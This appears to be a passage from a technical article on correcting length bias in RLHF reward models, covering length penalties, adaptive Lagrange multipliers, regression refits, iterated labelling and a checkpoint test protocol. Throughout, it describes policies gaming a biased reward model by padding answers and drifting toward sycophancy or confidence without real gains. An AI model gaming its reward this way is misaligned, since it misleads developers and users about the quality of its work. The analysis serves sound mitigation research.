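The Arena-Hard-Auto results are more convincing. These scores don't control for length, so a judge that favors long answers should have helped plain GRPO, yet GR³ did at least as well with about half the tokens. The length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for plain GRPO are less reliable because its answers are several times as long as the baseline's.

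With $\alpha=0.00133$, doubling an answer's length reduces its reward by only about 0.13%. Even this small penalty can outweigh a large difference in the original score once the policy's answers clearly beat the reference answers, because $R$ levels off near 1 and hardly changes with the score. For a group whose answers average 1,000 tokens, the table shows how many more points a 1,100-token answer needs from the reward model to match a 1,000-token answer after rescaling.

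| Lead of the 1,000-token answer over the reference answer | Extra points needed for 100 more tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.0003 |
| 3 points | 0.003 |
| 6 points | 0.05 |
| 8 points | 0.5 |

The penalty therefore becomes much stronger as the policy improves, even though $\alpha$ never changes. This may explain why answers in the GR³ chat run first grew and later shrank. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the method first secures better answers and then removes redundant text. But the penalty's strength depends on the lead over the reference answers, so it won't necessarily match how much the reward model overvalues length.

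### What a relative penalty misses

If all the answers in a group double in length, every ratio $|y_i|/\bar\ell$ and every penalty stays the same. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens get the same factors as answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. GR³ still favors the shorter answers within each group, so lengths drift upward only if the reward model's preference for length outweighs the penalty. But for a given lead over the reference answer, doubling the average length halves the penalty per token. If the reward model's bonus per token stays the same, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the bonus as answers grow. The leveling off of $R$ counteracts this, because longer answers with higher scores also have a larger lead.

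A relative penalty also cannot remove padding that all the answers share. If all eight begin with the same 50-token disclaimer, no comparison within the group favors leaving it out. Like a fixed penalty, a relative penalty also penalizes useful detail as much as repetition of the same length.

The choice of what to divide by matters too. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method for tasks with checkable answers, RLOO-LP, that penalizes correct answers by

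$$\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y|-\text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the current policy's correct answers to the prompt. On easy prompts, these answers may all have nearly the same length. With a standard deviation of 5 tokens, an answer 10 tokens above the mean incurs 88% of the maximum penalty. With a standard deviation of 200 tokens, it incurs 51%, barely more than an answer of average length.

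*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested this kind of penalty at two strengths. On MATH500, a fairly easy set of problems, accuracy was 76.0% at one strength and 60.5% at the other. Plain GRPO reached 87.2% and GR³ reached 88.7%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the same penalty left answers longer than GR³ did. The penalty cut reasoning where the model was consistent and allowed it where lengths varied.

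### Adjusting the penalty to reach a target

Another approach sets a target for average length and adjusts the penalty during training to meet it. The idea comes from constrained optimization, which Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied to reward scores instead of length in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 on dialogue with two rewards, one for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Raising either reward improved an independent quality measure up to a point, then worsened it.

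Moskovitz and colleagues made those turning points into constraints. Each reward had a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that training adjusted according to how far the reward was from its turning point. The best version outperformed PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the constraints 10% above or below the turning points reduced performance. Finding the turning points took ten preliminary runs, or repeated quality measurements within a single run, so the method needs some access to the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single language-model reward and again used a second, "gold" model to find the turning point.

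A length constraint is easier to measure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use nearly the same rule to train reasoning models on mathematics. If $B$ is the target, the policy trains on

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{|y|}{B}-1,\;0\right)$$

and after each batch with average length $\bar L$, the coefficient becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(\lambda+\eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big),\;0,\;\lambda_{\max}\right)$$

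Here $\lambda$ is in points per target length, $\eta$ is a step size, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and the ceiling $\lambda_{\max}$. The penalty rises while the average length is above the target and falls while it is below. It applies only to answers longer than the target because Liu and colleagues found that a penalty on all tokens drove the policy toward extremely short answers.

One LEASH run used a target of 4,000 tokens, a starting $\lambda$ of 0.1 and $\eta=0.005$. Suppose the average length in four successive batches falls as follows (much faster than in real training):

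| Average length | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.005 × 2 = 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 8,000 | 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 | 0.115 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.115 |
| 3,200 | 0.005 × (−0.2) = −0.001 | 0.114 |

The penalty is largest when the answers have already reached the target, and at 3,200 tokens it would take another 114 updates to return to zero. A larger $\eta$ shortens this lag but makes overshooting more likely. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy met a constraint, and that using little or no momentum in the updates helped.

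Li and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with a penalty fixed at its starting value. Each cell lists the average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and the average token count.

| Model and target | Before training | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
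| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

The adaptive rule did better in the first two rows and about the same in the third. A different fixed $\lambda$ might have done as well, so the rule's main advantage may be that developers don't have to search for a good value. All the averages exceed their targets because the rule controls length only on the training problems.

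LACONIC cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. An existing method with a fixed penalty coefficient reached 47.2% accuracy with an average of 3,277 tokens. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the one-sided penalty can reduce reward in an idealized version of the method. With their target of 2,000 tokens and cap of about 4,000, that limit is half of the maximum reward, which is a weak guarantee.

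Their ceiling on $\lambda$ is more useful because it ensures that a correct answer always scores above an incorrect one, however long the correct one is. The guarantee depends on the checker giving only 1 or 0. A learned reward model has no such scale, so developers using one would have to choose the ceiling some other way.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimizes the length budget for each question while requiring performance to stay above a threshold, so nobody has to choose a target length. In RLHF, the threshold would have to apply to the true reward, because padding could help satisfy a threshold on a biased reward model's score.

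### Reaching a target does not remove the bias

The earlier example with normally distributed lengths and no curvature, $r=q+ax$, shows the difference. With $\beta=1$, training on true quality alone would raise the average length from 200 to 225 tokens.

Suppose developers set the target at 200 tokens and, for simplicity, penalize every token. The multiplier settles at $\lambda=a+0.5$ points per standard deviation, where $a$ cancels the bias and 0.5 cancels the growth in length that better answers would have brought. Regressing the score on length alone caused the same overcorrection. If the reward model is unbiased, $a$ is zero and the multiplier still settles at 0.5, so a positive multiplier is not evidence of length bias.

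A target of 225 tokens would give $\lambda=a$, exactly the right correction. But developers can't know that target without knowing what training on the true reward would do, and the target changes with $\beta$. For example, it is 250 tokens at $\beta=0.5$.

A constraint on average length also doesn't control what fills the answers. In the example with detail and chatter, the share of longer answers that contained chatter could rise from 10% to 94% with no change in their length. If average length stays on target, the multiplier doesn't change.

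A length target can still be useful for other reasons, such as cost or reading time. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* puts the target in the request. Its training method adds word limits to the prompts of existing preference pairs and reverses the label when the preferred answer exceeds the limit and the other does not. The policy then learns to follow a stated limit, so one average length does not have to suit every prompt.

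### Length rules in technical reports

Published training recipes often use simpler rules. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes a soft penalty on answers that approach the length cutoff. The penalty has two fixed length settings and follows an earlier method, DAPO. In DAPO, an answer can grow without penalty until it enters a buffer zone before the limit, where the penalty rises steadily from zero to one point.

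Kimi k1.5 used a length correction that changes with the policy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes it as giving the shortest answer in a group a bonus of 0.5 and the longest a penalty of 0.5, both then multiplied by a weight. An incorrect answer can get the penalty but not the bonus. Training collapsed when the same paper tested the rule. The paper attributes the collapse to adding the length term to the reward without restricting it to successful answers.

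The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) treats length as a pass-or-fail condition. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it meets the requirements for format, length and diversity, and 0 otherwise. Within the permitted range, the length check favors neither longer nor shorter answers. This formula has no learned quality score, so it has no length bias from such a score to correct.

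These rules control the maximum or relative length of answers, but none of them estimates how much a reward model overvalues length.

### Repeating the regression on current answers

Developers who estimate the length bias by regression can repeat the regression as the policy changes. They score several answers from the current policy to each prompt and refit the within-prompt slope of reward on length. GRPO training already produces these answers and scores, so refitting takes little extra computation.

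The earlier example with a curved bias, $r=q+ax+\gamma x^2$ with $\gamma=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, shows both the benefit and a danger of updating the correction. Assume for now that developers can measure quality. The first correction subtracts $ax$, and the average length rises to 250 tokens, although 225 would be right. The regression on these answers gives a coefficient of $a+0.5$. If developers subtract that and train to the new optimum, the average falls back to 200 tokens. The next regression gives $a$ again, and subtracting it returns the average to 250.

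Moving the coefficient only halfway, to $a+0.25$, gives 225 tokens immediately, and the next regression confirms the value. With $\beta=0.6$, full updates are much worse. The average length first reaches 450 tokens, and the next correction is so large that the formula gives a negative length, which in practice means the shortest answers possible. Frequent small updates are therefore safer than occasional full ones, because they reduce the lag between the policy and the correction and limit the damage from any single estimate.

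In practice, developers can't measure quality for every answer. If they regress the score on length alone, repeating the regression doesn't reveal the error. In the example without curvature, the slope is $a+0.5$ both before and after training, so each regression leads to the same overcorrection.

Scores and lengths alone cannot determine the right length penalty $\lambda$, however many answers are sampled. Suppose one reward model adds 0.1 undeserved points for every 100 extra tokens, while another adds 0.1 points because those tokens improve the answer by that much. The scores and lengths can be identical, so any method that uses only scores and lengths must choose the same $\lambda$ for both models. But the right penalty is 0.001 per token for the first model and zero for the second.

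Developers can use people's choices to distinguish the two cases. Careful labelers choose the longer answer 50% of the time if the extra text is worthless and 52.5% of the time if it is worth 0.1 points. Developers need about 1,600 comparisons for that difference to equal two standard errors. If the answers differ by 400 tokens and the value per token is the same, the rates are 50% and 59.9%, and about 100 comparisons are enough.

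### Collecting new preference labels

Iterated RLHF collects human judgments in rounds. In each round, developers sample pairs of answers from the latest policy, have people label them, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. The new labels cover the lengths and content the policy now produces, including answers that were too rare in the original data to affect the reward model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the labelers, and its scores served as the true reward. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most methods used eight random seeds.

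The retrained reward models became more robust, and the policies' gold scores rose. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. After the fourth round, the policies still overoptimized slightly under every variant, raising their reward model's score without a matching rise in the gold score.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest labels. It also takes more compute, since the four reward models together process ten rounds' worth of data instead of four. Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy in each round was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies trained from other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so a new reward model may not be enough to undo behavior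 that the policy learned from the old one.

Each reward model also lags behind the policy. It learns from the previous policy's answers, and the next round of optimization changes the answers again. More frequent rounds shorten the lag but need more labeling. A simpler option is to have people rate answers throughout training and stop when the ratings decline. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that this is expensive. They also consider it a poor fit for rewards that combine several reward models, because each model stops being a useful guide at a different point.

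New labels only help with length bias if the labelers don't share it. If the gold model in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues had overvalued length, every new reward model would have learned the same bias while the gold scores kept rising. The same can happen when the labels come from AI judges or hurried people. Clear instructions may reduce the problem, as the token-budget instruction for book summaries apparently did.

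### A test protocol

Developers can take quick measurements at every checkpoint and collect labels when those measurements change. Before training, they set aside a few hundred prompts similar to the training prompts, sample eight answers to each from the reference policy, and record the length that 95% of the answers stay below.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss important changes, such as the early jump in length in Park and colleagues' DPO runs. It is safer to test whenever the average length has moved by half a standard deviation since the last fit, whenever the KL divergence has doubled, and at the end of training. These thresholds are rules of thumb.

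| Measure on current answers | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers above the recorded length, and share at the token cap | Above 20%, or rising at the cap | Label pairs at the new lengths |
| Within-prompt slope of the corrected reward against length | A change of more than two standard errors since the last fit | Label pairs before changing λ |
| How often people choose the longer answer, compared with the rate the corrected reward predicts | A gap of more than two standard errors | Refit the correction or retrain the reward model |
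| Accuracy on questions with known answers, confidence, sycophancy and formatting | Accuracy falls, or another feature keeps shifting, while the reward rises | Pause training and look for another bias |

Whether to refit the correction should depend on how well the corrected reward predicts people's choices. Suppose people compare 400 pairs of answers from the current policy, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and their lengths differ by 200 tokens on average. The corrected reward predicts that the longer answer will win 60% of the time, but people choose it 52% of the time. This 8-point gap is more than three standard errors, so the reward still overvalues length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score differences of about 0.41 and 0.08. Raising $\lambda$ by 0.0016 per token would roughly close the gap, but starting with half that increase is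 safer. If people had chosen the longer answer more often than predicted, the penalty would be too large.

The predicted rate must come from the corrected scores before GRPO rescales them. Pairs of equal length provide a control. If the predictions are just as far off for these pairs, the reward model's scores have the wrong scale, and a new length coefficient won't fix that. Developers should keep some of the labels out of the refit to test the new correction.

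The last row covers cases where the length correction works but the policy has begun to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies, through best-of-$n$ selection or full training. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

Developers can only detect fairly large errors from labels. With 400 labeled pairs, a gap of two standard errors is 5 percentage points, or about 0.2 points of reward. With $\beta=0.04$, an undeserved 0.2 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer by nearly 150. Developers would need about 21,000 comparisons to detect a bias that doubles those odds. At a low $\beta$, answers may therefore grow noticeably before developers can tell whether the growth is justified, which is a reason to lower $\beta$ in small steps and test after each one.
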